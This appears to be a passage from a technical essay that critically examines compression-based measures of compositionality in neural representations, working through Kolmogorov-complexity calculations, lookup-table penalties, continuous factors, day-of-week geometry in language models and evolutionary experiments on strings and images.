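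Tree reconstruction error also doesn't measure expressivity. If every input has two primitives and the rule is addition, a constant representation has an error of zero, since each primitive's vector can be half of the constant one. Andreas saw something similar when he trained a network on images of coloured digits to recognize visual concepts such as "digit 8 on a black background", with addition as the rule. The error was low at the start of training, when the representations hardly distinguished the inputs, then rose and later fell again. A low error can therefore mean either that a representation has reusable parts or that it hardly distinguishes the inputs.

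*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the method to language models. It divides each phrase in two according to its syntax tree and uses the model's own vectors for the two halves, rather than fitting new ones. It then looks for the function, within a chosen class, that best predicts the vector of the whole phrase from those two vectors. Researchers must still supply both the division and the class of functions.

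In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) study models such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same vector space. They start from known factors, such as three colours and two objects, and call the vectors for the six combinations decomposable if each is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector. Equivalently, changing the colour shifts the vector by the same amount for every object, which is the simple form of equivariance described above.

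Few sets of vectors satisfy this exactly, but the closest decomposable set is easy to find. With equal weights, the part vector for "green" is the average of the vectors for "green bike" and "green house", minus the average of all six. Trager and colleagues call these part vectors "ideal words". They note that "green house" has a meaning of its own, which can distort the average. They suggest giving such combinations less weight. In CLIP, sums of ideal words were often close to the actual vectors.

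The ratio covers more cases than either method, since it needs neither known factors nor a fixed rule. It could give a high score to a representation whose parts nobody had thought of, or whose parts combine in some way other than addition. But ideal words take only a few averages to compute, whereas C(Z) requires a search over all possible priors, sentences and functions. Elmoznino and colleagues estimated Cᴸ(Z) for real language systems but did not try to estimate C(Z) for a real network. They accept that methods with a fixed linear rule may be more stable, because such methods leave fewer modelling choices open.

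### The assumption about the shortest program

Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest program for Z may not have the four parts they assume, in which case their formula can far overestimate Z's Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the shortest program for a table filled with the digits of π contains no sentences.

They defend the assumption on the grounds that they want to find out whether neural representations resemble conscious human thought. If Fodor's conjecture about a language of thought is right, a program with sentences is the right kind of description. They argue that if a representation lacks this structure, the estimate of K(Z) will be wrong, but it will also be high, which will reveal that the structure is missing.

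This defence is incomplete because K(Z) is the numerator of the ratio. An overestimate of K(Z) lowers the score if the surplus bits go into f or the error correction, but raises it if they go into the sentences. According to the paper, the surplus should go into the error correction when a representation varies smoothly, but the form of the program doesn't guarantee this for every table.

Their proposed method for estimating C(Z) also assumes that neural networks can serve as the shortest p_w and f. They defend this assumption, which seems odd for networks with millions of weights, by arguing that training tends to find solutions far more compressible than the number of weights suggests, which would also help explain why networks generalize well. They consider the assumption justified for sufficiently complex representations, which excludes small tables like the one in the worked example.

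## What a lookup table costs in bits

A longer semantics function f lowers C(Z), so a lookup table that stores a separate, unrelated vector for each sentence should score low. Whether it does depends on sentence length, vocabulary size and the number of rows in Z.

### Exponential and linear growth

Suppose the rows of Z form tight clusters with centres at random positions, one cluster for every possible sentence. Elmoznino and colleagues give this as an example of very low compositionality. Since no centre helps to predict another, f has to list them all. With a vocabulary of |V| words and sentences of M words, the list has |V|ᴹ entries.

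Now suppose each centre consists of M shorter vectors joined end to end, one for each word in the sentence. The function f then needs only a table with one vector per vocabulary word and a short instruction to join them. The table has |V| entries, however long the sentences are. If a word can have a different vector at each position, the table has M × |V| entries, still far fewer than |V|ᴹ.

The synthetic data from the previous section have a vocabulary of 10 words, sentences of 16 words and rows of 64 numbers. A table of words contains 10 entries of four numbers each and takes 348 bits. A table of whole sentences would contain 10¹⁶ entries of 64 numbers each and take about 700 million gigabytes.

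K(Z) is the length of a program that prints N particular rows, so f only has to cover the sentences for those rows, not every possible sentence as this argument assumes. A table for 1,000 rows needs at most 1,000 entries, even if 10¹⁶ sentences are possible. The lookup table still scores low because, if all the sentences are different, storing their vectors takes about as many bits as listing the rows. Using sentences then saves no bits, and C(Z) is about 1.

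### Counting the possible mappings

*Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of mapping by counting how many there are of each. Elmoznino and colleagues cite this argument to explain why mappings that preserve structure are simpler. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives a proof.

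The argument concerns objects with m attributes, each with v possible values, and codewords of m symbols from an alphabet of v. There are vᵐ objects and vᵐ codewords, and a one-to-one mapping gives each object its own codeword. In Ren's smallest example, the objects are a blue box, a red box, a blue circle and a red circle, and the codewords are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Of the 24 one-to-one mappings, eight are compositional, with one digit giving the colour and the other giving the shape. In the remaining 16, at least one digit depends on both attributes. Specifying one mapping takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, if it can be any of the 24, and 3 bits if it must be one of the eight compositional ones.

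In general there are (vᵐ)! one-to-one mappings. A compositional mapping assigns each attribute to a position in the codeword, which it can do in m! ways, and then assigns a symbol to each value of each attribute, which it can do in v! ways per attribute. The costs are therefore at most

log₂ (vᵐ)! bits for an arbitrary mapping, and

log₂ [(v!)ᵐ × m!] bits for a compositional one,

plus a short program that decodes the description. With two attributes of eight values each, these come to 296 and 32 bits. A third attribute with eight values raises them to about 3,900 and 50 bits. Mappings can also fall in between. If one of the three attributes has its own position and the other two are scrambled together, the cost is about 310 bits.

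Ren's bounds are slightly different. Writing out the codewords of all 64 objects takes 384 bits, a looser bound than 296. For compositional mappings, Ren gives v log₂ v + m log₂ m, or 26 bits. This can't be right, because 26 bits can distinguish only 67 million mappings and there are 3.25 billion compositional ones. The formula seems to include the symbols for only one attribute. Including both gives 50 bits, which is still far below 384.

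These figures are upper bounds, and a particular mapping may have a much shorter description. For example, we can read an object's two values as a two-digit number in base eight and add one, going back to zero after the largest number. This mapping takes one line of code, but it isn't compositional, because the first digit changes whenever the second goes from 7 to 0. A short description therefore doesn't prove that a mapping is compositional.

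Such exceptions are rare, for the same reason that few strings of coin tosses can be compressed. Fewer than one in 2²⁶⁴ of the arbitrary mappings can have a description shorter than 32 bits. This supports the claim by Ren and colleagues that compositional mappings are much simpler than a typical non-compositional one. For mappings this small, however, the length of the decoding program could offset much of the difference.

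### Larger chunks

Elmoznino and colleagues test the penalty on intermediate cases by varying the chunk size, q, in their synthetic data. They divide each 16-word sentence into chunks of q words, give every possible chunk its own random vector, and join the vectors. A chunk size of 1 gives the table of words, and 16 gives the table of whole sentences.

The table below uses the paper's formulas and default settings, but the calculations do not appear in the paper. With 1,000 rows, changing the chunk size changes only the size of the lookup table. The sentences and their prior take 53,158 bits, and the errors take about 129,500 bits.

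| Chunk size q | Numbers in the lookup table | Bits for the lookup table | C(Z) with 1,000 rows | C(Z) with 1,000,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 348 | 1.409 | 1.410 |
| 2 | 800 | 6,953 | 1.390 | 1.410 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 1.39 million | 1.035 | 1.406 |
| 8 | 3.2 billion | 27.8 billion | 1.000 | 1.002 |

With 1,000 rows, the score falls as the chunks get longer, as it should. But the first step, to a chunk size of 2, lowers it by only 0.02, even though each pair of words now works like an idiom, since neither word has a meaning of its own. The lookup table is 20 times longer than before but still small compared with the 129,500 bits of noise.

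### How the number of rows changes the penalty

With a million rows, the penalty for a chunk size of 4 almost disappears. The program states the lookup table only once, while the sentences and the errors take more bits with every row. If T is the number of bits in the lookup table, the score is

C(Z) = 1 + (7 + 53.15 N) / (T + 129.5 N)

As N grows, T matters less, and the score approaches 1.41 for every chunk size. The score is about halfway from 1 to this limit when the errors take as many bits as the lookup table. This happens at 54 rows for a chunk size of 2, about 10,700 for a chunk size of 4, and 215 million for a chunk size of 8. Scores from samples of different sizes can therefore be in the wrong order. For example, a chunk size of 4 with a million rows scores higher than a chunk size of 2 with a thousand.

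One could argue that the high score for a chunk size of 4 is correct. A million sentences contain four million chunks, so each of the 10,000 possible chunks occurs about 400 times. The chunks are reusable parts, only larger than words. (A program could even make each chunk a single token, which is one of several ways in which a table can escape the penalty.)

This doesn't explain the scores of tables that have no reusable parts within a sentence. In the earlier example of 100 objects and 100 backgrounds, a lookup table could give each of the 10,000 pairs its own unrelated vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each. The table would take 81.9 million bits, and each picture would need 13.3 bits to name its pair. The score would be 1.16 with a million pictures and about 17 with 100 million. The layer that adds an object vector and a background vector scores about 9 with a million pictures, so a lookup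 table can score higher than a compositional layer if it has more pictures.

When both layers have 100 million pictures, the additive layer scores about 810, so the two are again ranked correctly. The difference remains large because these rows contain no noise. Without noise, the part of the score above 1 is always 50 times as large for the additive layer, because its part vectors take a fiftieth of the bits. With noise, both scores approach the same limit, so the difference between them approaches zero.

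Any two-part code behaves this way, because a complicated hypothesis takes more bits to describe and shortens the total only if there are enough data to compress. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the same trade-off in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* to explain which features neural networks learn. In their account, more data can rule out a trivial shortcut, but limiting the data can also stop a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable. On a partly synthetic benchmark, they find that networks move from one solution to the next in the same order as optimal two-part compressors. This dependence on the amount of data is useful for choosing a hypothesis but is a drawback for scoring a representation, because the layer doesn't change when we show it more pictures.

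### Table entries that never occur

Elmoznino and colleagues calculate C(Z) from the program that generated the data, which may not be the shortest program that outputs the data. With a chunk size of 4, their formula counts the bits for all 10,000 possible chunks. A sample of 1,000 sentences contains only 4,000 chunks, about 3,300 of them distinct, so about two-thirds of the lookup table is never used.

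The whole program takes 1.57 million bits, nearly three times the 556,000 bits needed to list the 64,000 numbers in Z directly. Even if the lookup table includes only the chunks that occur, the total is more than 600,000 bits. The formula's program becomes shorter than the direct list only after about 3,700 rows.

A better program stores only the roughly 615 chunks that occur more than once. It represents all the others by a single token meaning "miscellaneous", and the error correction supplies their numbers. This program has the form that the definition assumes, and it takes about 517,000 bits. Its score is 1.03, which is close to the 1.035 in the table above, though largely by coincidence. The sentences and the rest of the description both shrink to about a third of their earlier length, so the ratio barely changes.

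With a chunk size of 8, almost no chunk occurs twice in 1,000 sentences, so the direct list is the best description and the score is 1. C(Z) therefore still falls as chunks get longer after the correction, but the paper's formula greatly overestimates K(Z) for long chunks.

### Making scores comparable

A fair comparison needs at least the same inputs, number of rows (N) and precision. Matching these puts the chunk sizes in the right order, but the differences between their scores still depend on N. The gap between chunk sizes 1 and 4 is 0.37 with 1,000 rows and 0.004 with a million. It would be more informative to report the terms separately, with total bits for f and bits per row for sentences and errors. Readers could then estimate the score for any N, as long as the same program remained the shortest.

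If the underlying attributes are known, it is sensible to include every combination exactly once. With M attributes that have |V| values each, N is then |V|ᴹ, and the argument about exponential growth applies fully. A table of whole sentences can't reuse any entry, so it saves nothing over listing the rows. With one picture for each of the 10,000 scenes, the lookup table scores about 1 and the layer that adds vectors scores 1.08. If each scene could also have any of 100 kinds of lighting, there would be a million combinations but only 300 part vectors. The additive layer would score about 9, while the lookup table would stay at about 1.

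The synthetic data has 10¹⁶ possible sentences, which is too many to list. A practical substitute is to compare samples of the same size in which no sentence occurs twice. Tables of whole sentences then gain no advantage from repetition, but tables of chunks still do. A million different sentences repeat the same 10,000 four-word chunks, so a chunk size of 4 would still score about 1.406.

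## Must the parts be discrete?

In the examples so far, every sentence is made of words from a finite vocabulary, such as "cow" and "beach". But size, brightness and hue vary continuously, and a layer could represent them just as systematically. Elmoznino and colleagues give a smooth, continuous Z as an example of low compositionality. They argue that discrete sentences can only approximate such a table, which makes the error correction long and the score low.

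### The argument for discrete parts

The paper doesn't set out its case for discrete parts in one place, but it suggests three premises:

- A description in words is a finite string of symbols from a finite vocabulary.
- We can recombine parts only if we can recognize the same part in different wholes.
- The representations of interest are those that resemble conscious human thought, which Fodor's hypothesis takes to consist of discrete concepts.

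A finite vocabulary restricts very little, because a string of symbols can spell out a number. Ten digits and a decimal point are enough to state a size or a hue to any precision.

We can combine the size of one object with the hue of another if we know how the representation encodes size and how it encodes hue, even if the exact values never recur. This is an objection to the better argument for requiring discrete parts, which is that we can recognize them when they recur. "Cow" is the same word in every picture of a cow, whereas a size of exactly 3.7142 may never occur twice.

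Whether the appeal to human thought works depends on what the score is for. A definition restricted to discrete parts suits a test of Fodor's hypothesis, but a low score could then mean either that the representation has no reusable parts or that its parts vary continuously.

### What the sentences leave out

The comparison between the error correction, K(Z|W, f), and ineffability comes from research on consciousness. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) used information theory to explain why experience seems full of detail and hard to describe. In their account, richness is the amount of information in a conscious state, and ineffability is the amount lost in later processing. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) similarly attributes the feeling of ineffability to a leftover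 that words can't predict or compress. It contrasts the tens of megabits per second through the optic nerve with a limit of a few hundred bits per second for conscious report.

The error correction differs from this kind of ineffability in two ways. First, the program loses nothing, because it has to reproduce Z exactly. Second, the sentences leave out whatever would take more bits to name than naming it would save, even if words could express it. In the default synthetic data, the error correction consists of random noise, not an experience too subtle for language. In a real layer, it could also contain meaningful variation, such as the exact shade of a cow, and C(Z) does not distinguish that variation from noise.

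### The effect of rounding

The size of the error correction also depends on how finely we round the activations. The table below shows the earlier calculation for the default synthetic data (noise standard deviation 0.01), with only the grid spacing changed. This comparison is not in the paper.

| Grid spacing | Sentences and prior (bits) | Semantics function and errors (bits) | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
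| 0.1 | 53,158 | about 6,000 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 (default) | 53,158 | about 130,000 | 1.41 |
| 0.001 | 53,158 | about 344,000 | 1.15 |
| 0.0000001 | 53,158 | about 1.2 million | 1.04 |

Every row has the same words, word vectors, rule for joining them and sentence lengths, but each additional decimal digit adds log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to each of the 64,000 noise values. The finest spacing in the table is roughly that of 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, so storing the activations in an ordinary format would almost erase the score. With the coarsest spacing, nearly all the noise rounds to zero and the score is seven times the default.

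Scores should be compared at the same precision, and that precision should depend on which differences between activations affect the network's computation. We can't tell which differences those are from the number of digits in a file format.

### A circle, a line and a mixture

Rounding also undermines the claim that continuous representations score low. Suppose each row depends on a single angle θ, which could stand for hue. The row is a cos θ + b sin θ plus the default noise, where a and b are fixed random vectors of 64 numbers. Without the noise, the rows would lie on a nearly circular loop.

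We can describe this table by dividing the circle into regions, giving each region its own token and storing a separate vector for each token. Elmoznino and colleagues seem to have this kind of approximation in mind. The best vocabulary has about 115 tokens, and the whole description takes about 258,000 bits. The sentences can instead spell out θ in digits, and f can calculate the row from a and b. Stating θ to about one part in 1,440 takes 10.5 bits per row, and the whole description takes about 142,000 bits. C(Z) is based on the shortest description, so it uses the digits, and the score is 1.08.

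A straight line through the 64-dimensional space gets about the same score. Both scores are low because one variable takes few bits to state, compared with about 130 bits of noise per row. Without noise, the circle would score around 10, depending on the length of the code that calculates sines and cosines.

A mixture of continuous factors does better still. Suppose each row depends on 16 factors, such as the sizes and positions of several objects. Each factor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and multiplies its own vector of four numbers, each of typical size 1. Joining the 16 results end to end and adding the usual noise gives a row of 64 numbers. Changing one factor leaves the other 60 numbers alone, so most people would call this representation compositional. Elmoznino and colleagues treat disentanglement, in which each factor controls its own dimensions, as an extreme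 case of compositionality.

Writing out the 16 factors takes about 123 bits per row, whereas the 16 words of the default data take 53. C(Z) is about 1.9, higher than the 1.41 for discrete words, so the formula does not penalize continuous parts, contrary to the paper's description. However, a neural network that searches for sentences might not find decimal notation, so an estimated score could still be low.

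The formula gives the wrong parts. If a factor has the value 4.7, the tokens are "4" and "7", but the natural part is the whole factor. Writing the value in binary would change the tokens but keep the description about the same length. Requiring discrete tokens therefore leaves the score high but makes the sentences useless for describing what the representation is made of.

### Roles and fillers

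The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a different way to divide up a continuous vector in 1990. As *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains, he wanted to establish how a purely neural system could represent constituent structure. His tensor product representations separate roles, such as "object" and "background", from the fillers that occupy them, such as "cow" and "beach". Each role and each filler has its own vector. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) gives the formula for the whole:

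T = Σ (filler ⊗ role)

where the sum runs over all the pairs in the structure, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The role vectors must be linearly independent, which makes it possible to recover each filler exactly from T. A tensor product can also serve as a filler in a larger one, so the scheme can represent phrases within phrases.

The default synthetic data are a simple case. If there are 16 roles, each represented by a 1 in its own position and 0s in the other fifteen, and each filler has four numbers, then T is the 16 fillers joined end to end.

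*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) looks for this structure in trained networks. The researcher proposes a set of roles, such as positions in a sequence, and an optimizer finds the role and filler vectors that best predict the network's vectors. The paper concludes that recurrent networks trained to reproduce sequences of digits implicitly encode them this way, but that standard sentence encoders don't seem to learn robust representations of structure.

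The fillers in this research are usually symbols, so it shows that continuous vectors can have discrete parts. Elmoznino and colleagues would accept that. But the formula does not require a finite set of fillers. The mixture of 16 factors is also a tensor product, in which each filler is a fixed vector multiplied by a continuous amount. Recombination needs a fixed set of roles, but the fillers can vary continuously.

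### Days of the week in language models

The days of the week are the best-studied test of whether real networks use continuous fillers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle, and the months likewise. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as adding days to a date. Phrases such as "early morning" moved a day's activations slightly towards the previous day, and later times moved them towards the next. They concluded that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. If so, a position between Monday and Tuesday would have its own meaning, and seven discrete tokens could not represent every position on the circle.

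Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this directly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along the curve in equal steps. When they did this at layer 2, the later layers and the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, which may explain why an earlier experiment at that depth appeared to show a continuous ring.

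The gaps between the days did not seem to encode the time of day either. Stating a clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them by a similar amount. Moving the activations halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

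One of seven tokens therefore seems the right description of the day itself, and it takes at most log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. The circle is still useful for compression, because f can approximate the seven vectors with a centre, two directions and seven angles. But the same activations also moved gradually towards the centre of the circle as sentences expressed more doubt between two days. When a sentence was evenly split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when it was certain, but no further round the circle towards the other day. A complete description would probably need a token for the day and continuous amounts for certainty and time.

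The days of the week are also a favourable case for discreteness, since there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. They also found that the model's output scores for the names of the days account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

### What a continuous version would need

Elmoznino and colleagues concede that one could compress Z with a low-dimensional continuous code, which might lead to an equivalent or even identical definition of compositionality for continuous parts. Their 2026 definition drops token sentences but still applies to finite strings, such as images with four levels of intensity per colour channel.

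If the code were continuous, we would have to count the bits in its real numbers. One real number can hold a whole row, since we can interleave the digits of the row's 64 numbers and recover them with a short program. If real numbers added nothing to the description length, every table would therefore have a perfect description with one part per row. We could reasonably count their bits as we already do for rounded activations. Greater precision then makes the code longer and the errors smaller, so minimizing the total length also selects the precision, as it did for the angle of the circle.

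The rounding problem needs a separate remedy, such as letting the description leave a limited amount of error uncorrected. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest number of bits that meets such a limit. For a factor that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an allowed typical error of d, it is log₂(σ/d) bits. Once the grid is much finer than d, rounding more finely barely changes the number of bits needed.

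However, C(Z) depends heavily on the limit we choose. If we tolerate errors as large as the noise in the default synthetic data, the error correction disappears and C(Z) rises to its noiseless value of about 154. If we tolerate errors only half as large, the program needs about one bit for each noise value, and C(Z) falls to about 1.8. A better-motivated limit would be the largest error that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The experiments on the days of the week suggest that this limit would vary from place to place, because the same small step had little effect near a day and a large effect between two days.

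Varying the limit may be more informative than choosing one. Kolmogorov's structure function, which Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) discuss, gives the number of bits left to explain for each limit on the complexity of the model. A similar curve for sentence length could show whether the parts are discrete. In the mixture, each extra bit about a factor halves the error in four numbers and so saves about four bits, until the errors are as small as the noise. With ten random word vectors, learning which half of the vocabulary contains the word saves well under one bit, but choosing between the last two candidates saves more than 20 bits. Discrete parts would therefore appear as sudden drops in the curve, so researchers would not have to assume them in advance.

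Compression can also fail to identify continuous parts uniquely, a problem that words don't have. Suppose each row is size times one vector plus brightness times another, where size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve. We can replace size and brightness with their sum and their difference, suitably scaled, and adjust the two vectors to match. The new description reproduces the same rows and is about as long as the old one, so we can't tell from compression alone which pair of factors is the real one. The ambiguity usually disappears if the factors follow some other distribution or affect separate dimensions, because mixing them then makes the description longer.

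## Comparing the models of the parts with the model of the whole

The parts in the ratio C(Z) are tokens that describe the rows of a table. A newer definition from the same group uses pieces of the object itself as the parts, and depends on whether joining them changes the best model. Elmoznino (2025) introduced it in a blog post without experiments, and a version by Elmoznino and Lajoie, *Defining and quantifying compositional structure*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) added proofs and experiments that October. The definition applies to any finite string, which may encode a program, an image or a whole dataset.

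### Libraries that change when programs are joined

A programmer can shorten a program by moving repeated code into functions, which together form the program's library. Suppose two fragments of a program each contain the same 40-character calculation once. Turning it into a function adds, say, 10 characters for the definition and 8 for each call. In one fragment alone, the function would take 58 characters instead of 40, so the shortest version leaves it out. In the joined program, it takes 66 characters instead of 80, so the shortest version's library includes it.

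Joining can also change an existing function. In an example from Elmoznino, one fragment defines matrix multiplication, and the other computes the length of a vector by squaring its entries, adding them up and taking the square root. In the joint library, the length function instead multiplies the vector by itself and takes the square root, which is shorter to write because it can use the multiplication function.

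Sometimes joining two fragments adds nothing new. If one fragment only makes more calls to functions that the other already defines, the library stays the same, even though the fragments have a lot in common. If the fragments are unrelated, the joint library is larger but contains only the functions from the two old ones. Elmoznino and colleagues want a measure that is positive when joining adds or rewrites a function and zero in both these cases.

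### The Occam's razor model

For objects other than programs, a model takes the place of the library. With a model m, the two-part code for an object x has the length

K(m) + l_m(x)

where l_m(x) is the cost of x given the model.

Several models can tie for the shortest total. For example, if a model gives x a probability of 1, specifying x takes no more bits, but stating the model takes K(x) bits. The definition therefore selects the tied model with the smallest K(m), called the Occam's razor model, m_x. *Algorithmic information theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes a similar concept, the algorithmic minimal sufficient statistic, which separates the structure of x from its remaining randomness. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, m_x is a fair coin, and all 10,000 bits are in the second term. A string of 10,000 identical digits also has a very simple model, even though its K(x) is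 thousands of bits smaller than that of the coin tosses.

If x consists of x_a followed by x_b, with models m_a and m_b, the amount of novel compositional structure is

C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b).

This measure is the number of bits needed to write down the model of the whole, given the models of the parts. It is about zero if m_x is the same as m_a or m_b, or if m_x simply uses m_a for the first part and m_b for the second. It doesn't count structure within the parts, so two intricate programs joined together can score zero.

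### Why the class of models matters

Suppose x is a random block of 10,000 bits followed by an exact copy of itself. If any computable probability distribution can be a model, one model of x draws 10,000 random bits and prints them twice. It takes perhaps a few dozen bits to state and leaves the block itself to be encoded in the second term. The analogy with the library suggests that the joint model should instead store the block as a reusable part, which would make the score about 10,000 bits. Both models give the same total, so m_x is the simpler one, and the score is only a few dozen bits. A function shared by two programs could be left out of the model in the same way.

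The model can be just an interpreter that runs random bits as a program and stops after a fixed number of steps. The second term is then the length of the shortest program for x, so the total equals K(x), apart from the small terms that Elmoznino and colleagues ignore throughout. If the shortest program finishes within a limit that is easy to state, such as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, m_x is no more complex than this interpreter, whatever x contains. Novel structure would then be close to zero for every practical object.

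This agrees with *Algorithmic Statistics*, in which Gács, Tromp and Vitányi found that a string with a complex minimal sufficient statistic is "exotic", meaning that it shares a lot of information with the halting sequence, an infinite list of which programs halt. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models and initial segments of the Halting sequence* (2009) shows that such a statistic can be used to solve the halting problem for strings up to a certain length. Information about which programs halt is not what people usually mean by the structure of a song or a picture.

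The definition therefore needs a restricted class of models, such as grammars whose rules must be written out explicitly. Elmoznino and colleagues define m_x relative to a class, but they present the restricted classes in their experiments as approximations to an ideal. Treating the class as part of the definition would be more accurate.

### Novel structure and mutual information

The algorithmic mutual information of x_a and x_b is the number of bits saved by describing them together. It equals the sum of their separate complexities, K(x_a) and K(x_b), minus the complexity of the pair.

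Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had earlier proposed mutual information as a measure of the same phenomenon. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that this measure is too broad, because two parts can share information without revealing any novel structure. Suppose the same model, which takes c bits to state, is the best one for x_a, x_b and x. Describing the parts separately requires stating the model twice, while describing them jointly requires stating it only once, so the mutual information is at least c. But the model of the whole is already known from the parts, so there is no novel structure.

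"Defining the compositionality of representations by compression" also proves that novel structure implies mutual information. One can always describe x by describing its two parts separately, so m_x never gives a longer description than that. If m_x contains something new, its description must be shorter, unless the two descriptions are equally long. A shorter joint description means the mutual information is positive. The proof assumes there is no such tie. It also ignores small terms, which, as the paper notes, could make the difference between zero and a small positive amount of mutual information.

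The theorem does not specify how large the two quantities are. In the program with the 40-character calculation, defining the function saves 14 characters, but the function itself takes 50. Novel structure can therefore be much larger than the saving that justifies it.

### Structure profiles and the choice of tree

A single score describes one way of dividing an object in two. To cover several scales, one divides the parts repeatedly to form a tree and calculates the score at every join. Elmoznino and colleagues call the resulting set of scores a compositional structure profile. In a collection of images, for instance, edges and textures recur so often that they are worth including in the model of even a single picture. The concept of a cat may be worth including only after joining many pictures, and individual breeds only after many more.

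Different kinds of data should have recognizable profiles. Random or highly regular objects should have little novel structure anywhere, while music should have some at many scales. Independent samples from one source should stop adding novel structure once there are enough of them to identify the source. Since the order of such samples is arbitrary, Elmoznino suggests averaging the score over random subsets of each size.

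One can also add new data to all the earlier data, as in a school curriculum. A new lesson scores highly if it leads to a better joint account of the old and new material, whereas repetition and isolated facts score about zero. The paper suggests using this score to order training data or to reward an agent for choosing informative experiences, but it doesn't test either idea.

All these scores depend on the tree, and nobody knows whether an object has a correct one. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that the correct tree is the one with the largest total score, because it would tend to join pieces that share new structure. They prove that every branch of such a tree is also the best tree for its own piece, and that, apart from small terms, joining two pieces at a time is enough. They hope that the largest total will exceed K(m_x) for compositional objects and roughly equal it for others.

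Simple repetition is a counterexample, at least with the code from the paper's string experiment. In a string of 32 copies of the block 0123, each block on its own has an empty model, but two neighbouring blocks justify a 9.3-bit rule that stores 0123. If we pair up neighbouring blocks, we count this rule at 16 separate joins, for a total of 149 bits, so the largest total over all trees is at least 149 bits. The whole string needs the rule only once. The total is so high because separate branches cannot use each other's rules. The profile is more informative than the total, since it shows no novel structure above the lowest scale.

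### Evolving strings

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition by searching for objects with high scores. In the first experiment, the objects were strings of 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight. The model of a string was a grammar, a list of named replacement rules. With the rules A → 01 and B → AA, for example, B stands for 0101. A greedy algorithm added a rule only if it shortened the whole description.

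At each join, another algorithm compared the grammar of the joined string with the grammars of its two halves. Rule names are arbitrary, so it first matched rules with similar contents. Copying a rule from either half took no bits, changing a rule took a fixed number of bits for each changed symbol, and adding a new rule took the same number of bits for each of its symbols.

The researchers repeatedly cut each string in half until the pieces were four symbols long, which gave 31 joins at five scales. They divided each score by the length of the joined piece and averaged the results within each scale. The final reward combined the five averages in a way that favoured strings with some novel structure at every scale. An evolutionary algorithm started with 10,000 random strings and recombined and mutated the best ones for 2,000 generations. For comparison, the researchers evolved strings with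 a reward for the length of the whole string's grammar. They ran each version with ten random seeds.

The grammars of strings evolved for novel structure had fewer and shorter rules, but the rules were nested more deeply. The comparison strings had longer repeats with less nesting, and otherwise looked more like random strings. A large model is therefore not enough to produce a hierarchy.

However, the reward for novel structure also covers all five scales, while the comparison reward depends only on the complete string. Rewarding the length of the grammar at every scale, without subtracting what the halves already contain, might also have produced nested patterns. Without testing that reward, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the definition and how much from using several scales.

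### Evolving images

The second experiment used colour images of 64 by 64 pixels with four levels of intensity per channel. The model of each patch was a small neural network that predicted a pixel's colour from its position. The researchers trained the network on half the pixels and used the other half to decide when to stop. If it didn't predict the held-out pixels clearly better than the overall colour frequencies did, they used those frequencies as the model instead.

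At each join, the researchers combined the networks for four neighbouring patches and trained them further to imitate the network for the larger patch. The score was an estimate of how much the four networks had to learn, plus any remaining difference between their predictions and the larger network's. If the larger network only reproduces the four smaller ones side by side, the score is close to zero.

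Searching through individual pixels would have been impractical, so the researchers evolved another kind of network that generates images from coordinates. They used a population of 200 for 600 generations, with three random seeds. The networks evolved for novel structure were about as large and deep as those evolved for model length alone, but more of their units combined several inputs or fed into several later units. Their images had repeated shapes and a consistent palette, while many images from the networks evolved for model length alone were packed with unrelated horizontal and vertical bands.

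These differences fit the definition, but the evidence is weaker than for strings. The researchers judged the images themselves, and they acknowledge that it is hard to confirm a hierarchy of features by eye. The score may also be flawed, because it measures any difference between the larger network and the four smaller ones, including those caused by the larger network fitting its patch badly. An image that is hard to fit at large scales could therefore score highly without containing new structure.

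### Scores that depend on the code

Elmoznino and colleagues call the computable version "coding-strategy-dependent" and say it doesn't give an upper or lower bound on the ideal quantity. The length of a compressed file is an upper bound on K(x), but the new score depends on which model the search finds, and two models with nearly the same total length can be very different.

A small change in notation can therefore lower the score from 63 to zero in the program with the 40-character calculation. If defining the function adds 23 characters, the function saves one character in total, and the library grows by 63. If it adds 25 characters, the function saves nothing, and the library doesn't grow. A longer search can't increase the best total length, but it can replace the model with a different one, so more computing time doesn't necessarily bring the score closer to its ideal value.

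Scores are comparable only when they come from the same class of models, search method and code for comparing models. Even then, a score of zero may only mean that the models couldn't represent the pattern. *Defining the compositionality of representations by compression* doesn't test whether different compressors rank objects in the same order. Until someone does, a useful safeguard would be to report the range of scores for all models whose total length is within a few bits of the shortest found.

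### Noise and lookup tables under the two definitions

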